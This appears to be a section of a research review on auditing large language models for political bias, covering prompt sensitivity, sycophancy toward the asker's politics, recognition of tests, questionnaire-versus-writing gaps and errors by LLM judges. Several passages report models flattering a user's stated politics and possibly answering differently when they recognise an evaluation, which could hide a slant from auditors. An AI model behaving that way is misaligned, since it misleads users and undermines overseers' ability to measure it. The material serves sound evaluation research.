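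Averaging over languages makes an overall score more reliable but can hide a slant that appears in only a few languages. If slanted text moved a model's score by two points in one of 14 languages and left the others unchanged, the average would move by only about 0.14 points. An auditor looking for favouritism toward a particular state should therefore also report each language's score.

### How much does phrasing matter?

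Other evidence suggests that scores are fairly robust. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) placed 96.3% of models in the PCT's left-libertarian quadrant. They then gave the PCT and two similar quizzes to seven models, using ten prompt openings based on those of Röttger and colleagues. For each axis, they calculated the share of the total variation in scores that each factor accounted for (eta squared). On the PCT's economic axis, model identity accounted for 96.9% and the opening for 0.53%. On the social axis, they accounted for 94.8% and 0.58%. Barmettler cites this as over 90% for model identity and under 2% for phrasing, and concludes that comparisons between models are robust.

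That conclusion is reasonable for models whose scores are far apart. If three models score −6, −4 and −2, and a change of wording typically moves each by 0.3 points, their order will almost never change. But a wording effect of that size could easily hide a shift in one model from −4.0 to −3.7.

Eta squared doesn't reveal the size of the wording effect in points, because it also depends on how far apart the models are. For a rough conversion, one can borrow the spread from *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), in which 24 models had a standard deviation of 1.74 points on the economic axis. If Sakhawat and colleagues' seven models were similarly spread out, the 3.1% of variation that model identity leaves unexplained would correspond to:

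1.74 × √(0.031 / 0.969) ≈ 0.31 points

This is the typical distance between a model's score under one opening and its own average. In the table, that distance stays fixed and only the size of the differences between models changes.

| Standard deviation between models | Share of variance due to model identity |
|---|---|
| 1.74 points | 97% |
| 0.5 points | 72% |
| 0.1 points | 9% |

The last row could represent several versions of one model, trained on slightly different mixtures of text. The questionnaire would be as sensitive to wording as before, but differences between the versions would explain very little of the variation in scores.

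The 0.53% for phrasing also leaves out part of the wording effect, because it counts only the average shift an opening causes across all seven models. If an opening moves one model to the left and another to the right, the shifts cancel out in this figure and count as unexplained variation, along with random noise. In the same rough conversion, the average effect of an opening is about 0.13 points, and the unexplained variation is about 0.28. An auditor who gives two models the same prompts removes the effect they share from the comparison. Two versions of one model probably react to wording in similar ways, so using the same prompts should remove more of the noise for them than for unrelated models.

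Sakhawat and colleagues also made fewer kinds of changes than some other researchers did. They changed the opening but left the statements alone, arguing that even a small rewording of a standard questionnaire would require new evidence that it still measures the same thing. That is a fair objection to careless paraphrasing, but their figures therefore do not cover the reworded statements that changed answers in Haller and colleagues' study, or the changes of language that Debevc and colleagues found so influential.

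The disagreement with Röttger and colleagues is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Ten random draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, so their economic gaps of 1.7 and 2.4 points imply standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.8, two to three times the rough estimate of 0.31. Newer models may be more stable, and temperature may also contribute to the difference, since Sakhawat and colleagues set it to 0.7 instead of zero.

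Even the ranking of models can change with the questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues ranked 11 models by the Political Compass Test (PCT) and by questions from the World Values Survey. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.71 for economic questions and 0.60 for cultural ones. If there were no ties, 8 of the 55 pairs of models were in opposite orders on the economic questions and 11 on the cultural ones.

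In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, nine models kept their original stance on individual issues under all four alternative ways of prompting in 118 of 216 cases. Adding an opposing argument to the prompt changed the stance 45 times, and changing the language did so 30 times. A model that changes its stance after reading an argument is persuadable, which is different from being sensitive to an irrelevant detail.

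### The same chatbot on another day

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by recent American presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States. Each configuration scored every action twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. All five ranked the administrations in the same order: Obama, Biden, Trump's first term, Trump's second term. When two configurations judged the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only 4.3% of the time.

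The smaller differences follow the same pattern as the PCT results. Most pairs of configurations differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points per action. Two runs of the same configuration on the same day, with identical prompts, differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort differed by 0.38, about as much as two runs at the same level. The method could therefore distinguish most of the chatbots from one another but not the two effort levels of Claude Opus 5.

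Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. The order of the 40 actions changed each day, and Vasilyev attributes the difference mainly to this, because one more day of news could hardly alter a judgment about events months or years old.

Larger shifts occurred when companies changed their services. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five days in the week before its successor's release. Mistral's judgments and chat interface both changed in the middle of the month, and its judgments stayed different. An ordinary user would have seen little or no sign of these changes. An auditor who tested a chatbot before and after such a change could easily mistake it for the effect of new training data, even with a perfectly consistent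 questionnaire.

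## Does the answer depend on who the model thinks is asking?

Telling a model that the asker is a conservative or a progressive can change its political answers far more than rewording the question usually does. Researchers call this adjustment to suit the user's apparent views sycophancy. An auditor and an ordinary user may therefore get different answers to the same question.

### The same questions from different askers

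Törnberg and Schimmel measured this effect in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They first asked each model 1,643 questions with no introduction: the PCT, 25 items from a Pew quiz on political types, and 1,556 questions from Pew polls. They then selected 587 of these questions, made up of the PCT, the quiz items and the 500 poll questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. They asked each model these questions under six conditions, which brought the total to 30,990 responses.

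In one condition, the questions again had no introduction. In the other five, a sentence before each question identified the asker as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a researcher at a progressive think tank, a researcher at a conservative think tank, or a university researcher auditing AI. The Republican version read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same.

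For each poll question, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance to check whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. The table gives the results for the 500 divisive questions.

| Asker | Share of answers closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no introduction |
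| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue lowered each model's share by 28 to 62 percentage points. It also moved five of the six models from the left of the PCT's midpoint to the right. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. The think-tank cues produced the same pattern, but more weakly.

### Why the conservative cue moved the models further

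Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far toward the conservative asker as toward the progressive one. The exact ratio means little, because the leftward movement was close to zero on their distance measure. When they averaged four runs, the progressive cue changed the models' mean distance from Democrats by 0.000. Measured by share of questions, however, the progressive cue had an effect of 10 to 17 points.

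The most likely reason for the difference is a ceiling effect. If a model sides with Democrats on 75% of questions, that share can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by 75. Depending on the model, the progressive cue produced roughly a third to three quarters of the largest possible rise, and the conservative cue produced about two fifths to four fifths of the largest possible fall. Measured this way, the two cues had fairly similar effects.

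Törnberg and Schimmel support the ceiling explanation with a correlation. Models that leaned further left when the asker gave no introduction moved further right for the conservative asker (*r* = +0.80). They take this as evidence that the models accommodate the asker, because they argue that a model with a fixed ideology would have resisted the cue.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. With six models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The baseline is also part of both quantities being correlated, because the shift is the difference between the baseline and the later score. If the scores before and after the cue were unrelated and equally spread out, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.71. But the scores were about four times as spread out after the cue, which would lower that figure to about 0.2. The overlap therefore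 probably explains only part of the result.

We also can't tell from the correlation why the models moved. If every model treated the cue as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, they would all end up in roughly the same place, and those that started furthest left would move furthest. The wording of the cue allows this explanation, but the think-tank cues make it less likely to be the whole explanation, because saying that one works at the Heritage Foundation isn't a request to adopt a view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some instruction-following almost certainly contributed.

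### Does the implied asker explain the left lean?

A prompt can suggest who is asking even when the asker gives no introduction. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the person behind such a prompt, 94% of 353 descriptions named a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. Most of the descriptions cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no introduction, the models chose the Democrat-coded answer (the option whose popularity among Democrats most exceeded its popularity among Republicans) 75% of the time and the Republican-coded one 11% of the time. They chose the Democrat-coded answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that standard audits partly measure accommodation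 to a researcher who seems to want left-leaning answers.

That is plausible, but the 75% may have another explanation. A model may predict that the asker wants to hear whichever answer the model treats as correct, in which case the model's lean produces the expectation and not the reverse. The models also placed the default asker at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), just below the midpoint of 4.

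A better test is to replace the implied researcher with someone else. Törnberg and Schimmel described the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree with a postal survey. On the 30 questions, these descriptions changed the average distance from Democrats by +0.035, −0.008 and +0.032, respectively, compared with +0.469 for the conservative cue. If the left lean were mainly politeness toward a researcher, describing the asker as a retiree should have reduced it much more, although the multiple-choice format may still have suggested a researcher. The effect also varied between models. With the ordinary American, GPT-5's distance rose from 0.172 to 0.315, while DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly.

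The baseline lean is therefore real in practice, as Törnberg and Schimmel agree, because a user who reveals nothing about themselves will get answers closer to Democrats' answers on most of these questions. But their results undermine the assumption that the same model will give those answers to everyone.

### Newer models and less obvious cues

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a clearer cue. It put a short biography of the user before questions from national election surveys. The biography began with a line such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", then gave the user's education and political ideology. All eight models in this analysis shifted their answers toward the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race,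 gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

In this study, the liberal label had the larger effect on six of the eight models. It moved GPT-6 Luna by 0.51 points, while the conservative label moved it by 0.17. The study compared each label with a user described as ideologically neutral, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel asked different questions and compared their cues with no introduction. Calling a user neutral may pull answers toward the centre and leave more room to move left. Whatever explains the difference, an auditor shouldn't assume that models accommodate conservatives more than they accommodate liberals.

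A user's stated identity and stated opinion can affect the same model differently. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for short commentaries on news items. A label such as "Committed Conservatives" moved every model toward the stance that the model associated with that group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. However, the models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5 moved strongly toward the label's side but slightly away from a stated opinion, so an audit that used only opinions would have rated it as resistant to sycophancy.

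Users can also reveal their politics without stating them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced phrases such as "the Ukrainian government" with "the Kiev regime" without changing the underlying policy question. Across all their topics, such changes reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models inferred participants' political views from their earlier conversations, and the participants tended to rate these inferences as somewhat or very accurate. A chatbot with a memory may therefore be able to infer a regular user's politics fairly well, but an auditor with a new account gives it almost no information to use.

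### Recognising a political test

A model might also answer differently because it recognises a questionnaire as a test, whatever it infers about the asker's politics. Current models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The transcripts included some opinion questions, but Li and colleagues did not report a separate score for political questionnaires. They also asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested.

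*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity differed between test prompts and real users' prompts, which gives models some internal basis for telling them apart. The difference was present in base models and became clearer after fine-tuning on example dialogues. Political questionnaires are probably easy to recognise because their answer options are fixed. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found that models distinguished even open-ended prompts built from templates more sharply than people did, but it did not test whether this changed the models' answers.

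The closest evidence that models answer differently when they recognize a test comes from personality tests. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire in batches of different sizes. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time when given five questions. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at once instead of one, its scores moved toward socially desirable traits by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling it that a single question came from a personality survey had about the same effect as asking five together. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, also found that nine models gave socially desirable answers on rating scales. Making the models choose between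 two equally desirable statements greatly reduced this bias.

None of these studies shows that a model changes its political answers because it recognises a test. Törnberg and Schimmel's university-auditor cue made little difference, but the models already assumed that the default asker was a researcher, so the cue added little information. Models may also give socially approved answers without recognising a test. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with short descriptions of job applicants, tenants and other people. With human respondents, this method helps to hide a survey's purpose and makes answers less guarded. The models still gave socially desirable answers, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to post-training. If a model also gives such answers to users, a questionnaire could accurately measure its ordinary behaviour even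 if the model recognises the test.

To settle the question, researchers would need to keep the apparent asker the same while asking the same political questions both in forms that the model recognises as a test and in forms that it doesn't. They could also alter the model's internal representation of being tested, which changed safety-related behaviour in experiments that Li and colleagues cite.

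### An audit with several askers

Sycophancy could hide an allegiance from an auditor. In pretraining, a model learns which opinions tend to follow which self-descriptions. Suppose that most of the extra pro-government text in the invented country from the first section was written for government supporters. The model might then favour the government mainly when a user sounds like a supporter, and give balanced answers to an auditor who writes neutrally. No study described here has shown this with a slanted corpus, but a test with a single asker could not rule it out.

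An auditor could ask a model the same 40 questions about the government and the opposition while posing as four different people: someone who reveals nothing, an undecided voter, a government supporter and an opposition supporter. Each question would start a new conversation, and the auditor would repeat it several times with different wordings of the introduction. The auditor would score each answer from −1 (favours the opposition) to +1 (favours the government). The numbers below are invented to show how an auditor could read the results.

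| Nothing revealed | Undecided voter | Government supporter | Opposition supporter | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No favouritism on these questions |
| +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Favours the government whoever asks |
| 0 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | Flatters both sides equally; no sign of allegiance |
| 0 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | Favours the government only when talking to its supporters |
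| +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 | Favours the government by default, but opposition supporters can reverse this |

An auditor who revealed nothing would record 0 for both the model that flatters everyone and the one that flatters only government supporters. The average of the two supporters' scores distinguishes these models, because it is 0 for the first and +0.2 for the second. But that average is also 0 in the last row, where the model favours the government by default, so the auditor should report all four scores. Törnberg and Schimmel found a pattern similar to the last row, with Democrats in the government's place.

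One-sided flattery needs a further check, because the model may have too little information about the opposition party to predict what its supporters want to hear. The auditor could ask the model to describe each party's positions, then repeat the test with the asker stating an opinion instead of a party. If the model's score for an undecided voter differs from its score for an asker who reveals nothing, the plain prompt probably contains a cue about who is asking.

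Researchers should count refusals separately for each group of users, because leaving them out could make the model look more or less even-handed than it is. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no usable rating for 47% of prompts from conservative users and 37% of those from liberal users.

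## Do questionnaire answers predict what a model writes and decides?

Questionnaire answers roughly indicate a model's general political lean, but they poorly predict what it will write or choose on a particular issue. People rarely give a chatbot a questionnaire, but they do ask it to draft a speech, explain a law or compare two candidates, and a political tilt from its training data would reach them through those responses.

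### From multiple choice to essays

Röttger and colleagues' 2024 study of the PCT also compared multiple-choice answers with longer texts. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write a blog post, opinion piece or similar text giving an opinion on each statement. They worded the request in ten ways, each telling the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and it matched the human labels on 199 of a sample of 200 texts.

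GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most of its texts. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. Neither model shifted the other way on any statement, so the format probably pushed the answers in one direction. The models may have tended to object when writing an opinion piece, or to agree when given a list of options. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite the second tendency, called acquiescence, as a reason for using open questions as well as rating scales.

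Röttger and colleagues report that the texts the models wrote were more right-leaning and more libertarian than their multiple-choice answers. The rightward shift could easily be chance, since the reported percentages correspond to only 4 of 6 changed answers on economic statements moving right for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral.

Later comparisons have given mixed results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, says the direction of the format effect is disputed and cites one study that found fairly consistent answers across formats. In a probe about China, *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that six of seven models gave answers that pointed the same way whether they were forced to choose or could reason freely first. But *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which had models react to politicians' social media posts, found limited consistency across prompting methods.

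Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, made a similar comparison for personal values such as tradition and security. They used 104 real requests for advice or information, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values or personality traits, and measured the probability that eight open models gave each reply. Two value questionnaires ranked a model's values in much the same order (an average correlation of 0.74), but the correlation between either questionnaire and the replies was only about 0.3. Human participants' questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the weak correlation in models isn't simply a result of the two methods measuring unrelated things.

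Song and colleagues think the gap arises partly because questionnaire items make their topic obvious, so models give socially desirable answers, a problem that also affects personality tests. When the researchers disguised what the items measured, the models' answers became less consistent. The study did not cover party politics, and the models chose among ready-made replies instead of writing their own.

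### What models write about political issues

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary requests, starting with 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The team extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write me a poeem about" (the user's spelling). They worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every request with every version of each issue gave 2.49 million prompts, of which the team used 636,000. Eight models answered each prompt five times, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, classified the answers on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con".

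When the issue was worded neutrally, each model took the same stance in at least half of its own texts on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and was usually neutral on 69 and usually positive or negative on the other 111. The researchers also compared the models' stances on 20 issues with the views of American voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 issues.

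This broadly matches the left lean that most questionnaires find. The study did not give the same models a questionnaire on the same issues, so it doesn't show how well questionnaire answers predict a model's writing on each issue. Some of the issue names also sound like good causes. GPT-4o-mini wrote most positively about topics such as "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", and a model with no political lean might do the same.

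IssueBench also measured how willingly a model argues for a side the user has chosen, which no questionnaire covers. GPT-4o-mini usually complied, but on 86 issues it tended to add some positive points when asked to write negatively. The more one-sidedly positive its default texts were, the less often it wrote a purely negative one on request (a correlation of −0.65). A model that favoured a government might therefore criticise it when asked, but with more reservations than when criticising the opposition.

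GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral when it wrote about "US Democrats and Republicans", but this is limited evidence that it favours neither party, because a request that names both invites a balanced comparison. An auditor who suspects favouritism needs to ask about each party separately.

### Questionnaires and referendums

Barmettler, whose Smartvote analysis covered 66 models, used the 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 to test whether questionnaire answers predict concrete decisions. In the main test, nine leading models read a short official summary of each referendum in German and had to answer only "yes" or "no". Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the questions, which left eight models.

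Barmettler compared the models' votes with the recommendations of the six main parties. For each model, he calculated the rank correlation between the parties' positions from left to right and the model's agreement with them. A value of −1 means agreement falls with each step to the right, and +1 means it rises with each step. If agreement peaks in the middle, the value is near zero.

| | Smartvote | Referendums |
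|---|---|---|
| Questions in the analysis | 67 | 48 |
| Possible answers | Yes, rather yes, rather no, no | Yes, no |
| Mean correlation for the eight models | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Social Democrats compared with the centrist Die Mitte | 4 points higher agreement | 22 points lower agreement |

Agreement was highest with the left on Smartvote and with the centre on the referendums, where five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte. The correlation rose for every model (*p* = 0.008, the lowest possible value with eight models). A model's left-right position on Smartvote did not predict whether its votes were closer to the Social Democrats or to the right-wing SVP (correlation of −0.25, *p* = 0.55).

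Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has concrete downsides. Grok voted "yes" on only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Such caution can look like centrism. Suppose a left-wing party recommends "yes" on 30 of 48 votes and a centrist party on 20. A model that always votes "no" will agree with the left-wing party 18 times and with the centrist party 28 times, whatever the proposals are about. But none of the other six models voted "no" significantly more than half the time, so a habit of rejecting everything can't explain the whole shift.

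The lack of a link between the two tests is weaker evidence than the change in pattern. With eight models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. The models' Smartvote positions were also very similar. As a group, all 66 varied less on the main left-right dimension than the politicians within four of the six parties, which left little variation that could have predicted results on the other test.

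The change from four answer options to two also complicates the comparison. Barmettler argues that it would lower agreement overall but couldn't reverse the pattern, and his Smartvote formula slightly favours moderate parties, a bias in the opposite direction from his finding. But he accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. Converting the Smartvote answers to "yes" and "no" and repeating the comparison would help separate them. The two tests also asked about different policies, so the choice of topics could have contributed to the pattern.

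The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority on 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop for votes held after a model's release, but each of his two examples had only eight such votes. He also argues that memorizing results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But it could if voters usually sided with the centrist parties.

Both tests forced the models to choose, and a one-word vote is far from what users ask for, so the study compares general proposals with specific ones rather than questionnaires with free writing. Even so, an auditor looking for favouritism toward the authorities would have drawn different conclusions from the two tests. DeepSeek's votes matched the Swiss government's recommendation 89.1% of the time and Die Mitte's 88.4% of the time. Barmettler interprets this as centrism, but the two rates are too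 close to distinguish centrism from deference to the government.

### Prompts that suggest an answer

A free-writing test can itself create a political lean if its prompts are not neutral. To examine this, Chalkidis prepared two sets of 2,700 prompts on six contested topics. One set used templates in the style of IssueBench, with a fixed phrase such as "What is your opinion on" followed by the topic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set as complete prompts, using real user messages as examples. Both sets included neutral and one-sided prompts, and asked for writing help, information or opinions.

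Chalkidis gave the prompts to GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 and had three other models score the answers from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. The table shows how far GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral prompts leaned.

| Topic and direction of lean | Task | Templates | Complete prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, toward urgent action | Information | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| | Opinion | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| | Writing | 1.56 | 0.06 |
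| Russia and Ukraine, toward Ukraine | Information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| | Opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| | Writing | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Immigration, toward more open policy | Information | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | Opinion | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | Writing | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Across all six topics, answers to the neutral templates were 0.48 points from neutral on average, compared with 0.07 for the complete prompts. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference, which Chalkidis attributes to the phrases that filled the templates. The climate phrase included "the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed, and the Ukraine phrase referred to "the Russian invasion". He had already removed a climate phrase about "severity" that produced an even stronger lean.

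The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, because a prompt can also push a model toward the middle. One of the generated prompts is a request for a fair solution that both Israelis and Palestinians could accept, and even a partisan model would probably give a balanced answer. The generated prompts also depend on how Claude portrays a neutral user. Human annotators found them about as realistic as real prompts and more realistic than the templates, but the results from both sets still depend on the wording.

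Comparing models on the same prompts is more useful to an auditor than interpreting one model's distance from zero. If a prompt template adds a point of lean to every model's score, the difference between two models can still be informative. The comparison works less well when a model already leans so strongly that its score can't move much further.

### Errors in judging the texts

Free writing also has to be scored, usually by an LLM judge. Debevc and colleagues found that such judges agree on a text's broad stance but not on subtler qualities. Similarly, IssueBench's judge, Llama 3.1, almost never mistook support for opposition but was less accurate about how strong a stance was. Its F1 score was 0.88 when strength was ignored and 0.77 on the full scale, mainly because it confused texts that "only" supported or opposed an issue with texts that "mostly" did.

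Fu and colleagues had three people rate the political lean of 100 texts and compared their average rating with the average from three LLM judges. The correlation was 0.626, so the judges' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers chose texts on which the judges disagreed most, so the correlation may be higher for ordinary answers.

Some labelling errors make a lean look smaller. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that all three models it tested as annotators softened strong political judgments toward neutral. Suppose a model writes 60 texts that favour a government and 40 that criticise it, a difference of 20. If the judge mislabels a quarter of each group as neutral, it counts 45 and 30, and the difference falls to 15. If it mislabels only a quarter of the favourable texts, it counts 45 and 40, and the difference falls to 5. The second error is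 plausible when the judge learned from the same slanted news as the model it is judging, because it may then label mild praise of the government as neutral.

Cautious labelling of answers can also change how models compare. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score on one set of multiple-choice questions and the lowest when models answered in their own words. The model that labelled the free answers was instructed to count every expression of uncertainty as "unknown", so a lower score may not mean less bias, according to the paper.

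Judges can also put the neutral point in the wrong place. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had eight models role-play 20 political conflicts, such as a workplace dispute over a union, in four stages of increasing pressure. Three LLM judges scored the answers from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The models took firmer positions during the role-play than when asked directly, but their average lean barely changed between the first and last stages.

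Khetan and Khetan also gave the judges three texts with a known slant. The left-wing text scored 50.1, the right-wing text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5. Seven of the eight models had average scores between about 25 and 39. If the judges made the same error on the models' texts as on the balanced one, those models' real lean was closer to 9 to 23, though one text is too few for a precise correction. The three judges agreed closely with one another and still placed the balanced text on the left, so agreement between judges is not enough to establish that their scores are accurate.

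Chalkidis chose judge models from China, Europe and the United States to reduce this risk. They agreed least about Ukraine, where the Chinese model, DeepSeek, differed most from the other two. He did not compare their labels with human ones. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors that instead measured slant by how users perceived the answers. Readers are less likely to notice a missing fact than a partisan tone.

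### Looking for unequal treatment

A model may state no political opinion and still write a better essay for one side than for the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for this kind of unequal treatment, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request from opposing political positions, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported.

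Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The comparison was not entirely equal, because Anthropic used a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) to tell its own models to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

In a check, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The models' remaining disagreements were systematic. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer only remarked that the issue was complex, or when one side's case was clearly more persuasive, while Sonnet 4.5 marked such pairs as uneven. A subtle political bias would probably produce many such pairs,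 so the result would depend on which model judged them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

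OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If only one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, up to 10% of the political answers could be biased. The method scores each answer separately, so every article could pass even if a model added a mild warning to all articles about the opposition and none to those about the government.

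Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a test for such differences, which they call covert political bias, in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They paired 50 left-wing topics with right-wing counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each one. For "Sentiment Consistency", a judge read both answers together and looked for 38 techniques, including selective facts, loaded wording and stricter demands for evidence. For "Helpfulness Consistency", the judge rated each answer separately on how directly it fulfilled the user's request.

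Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's even-handedness test on some of the same models, and the results were very different.

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

A model can therefore help both sides about equally while describing them in noticeably different ways. However, the percentages don't have the same meaning, and a low Sentiment Consistency score doesn't show which side benefits. A model that favours the left on half of the pairs and the right on the other half could score the same as one that always favours the left, so an auditor looking for allegiance would need to record the direction of every difference.

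Helpfulness Consistency has a similar weakness because it averages separate answers. If a model fully helped one side and always refused the other, it would score about 50%, the same as a model that partly helped both. The pairs are also not exact equivalents. Obama and Reagan had different records, so two fair essays about them would differ in their mix of praise and criticism.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat the two sides more equally. About 1,000 prompts were enough to raise its Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5%. A developer can therefore remove much of the visible difference in post-training, so a good score is weak evidence that the pretraining corpus was balanced.

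All three tests mainly cover American politics and single answers, so they could easily miss favouritism toward a party in another country. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the paired method to countries by swapping them in legally equivalent scenarios. Even a well-matched pair may not reveal missing information. If the training corpus lacks newspapers that criticise the government, the model could write equally long and confident criticisms of the government and the opposition but leave out the government's most serious scandals. The judge would need to know about those scandals to mark the answers as unequal.

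Unequal treatment can also occur in tasks that involve no opinion. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measured the probability that ten models gave to texts from different parties, in datasets covering 37 languages. The models gave some parties' texts lower probabilities than other parties' texts and tended to translate them less well. A base model's probabilities predicted how well its post-trained version translated, which suggests that the difference came mostly from pretraining. Some parties may write in a more unusual style, so a poor translation isn't proof of political favouritism. But a party's supporters would still get worse translations, which a questionnaire about taxes and immigration would not detect.

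## Do scores move when the training data is deliberately slanted?

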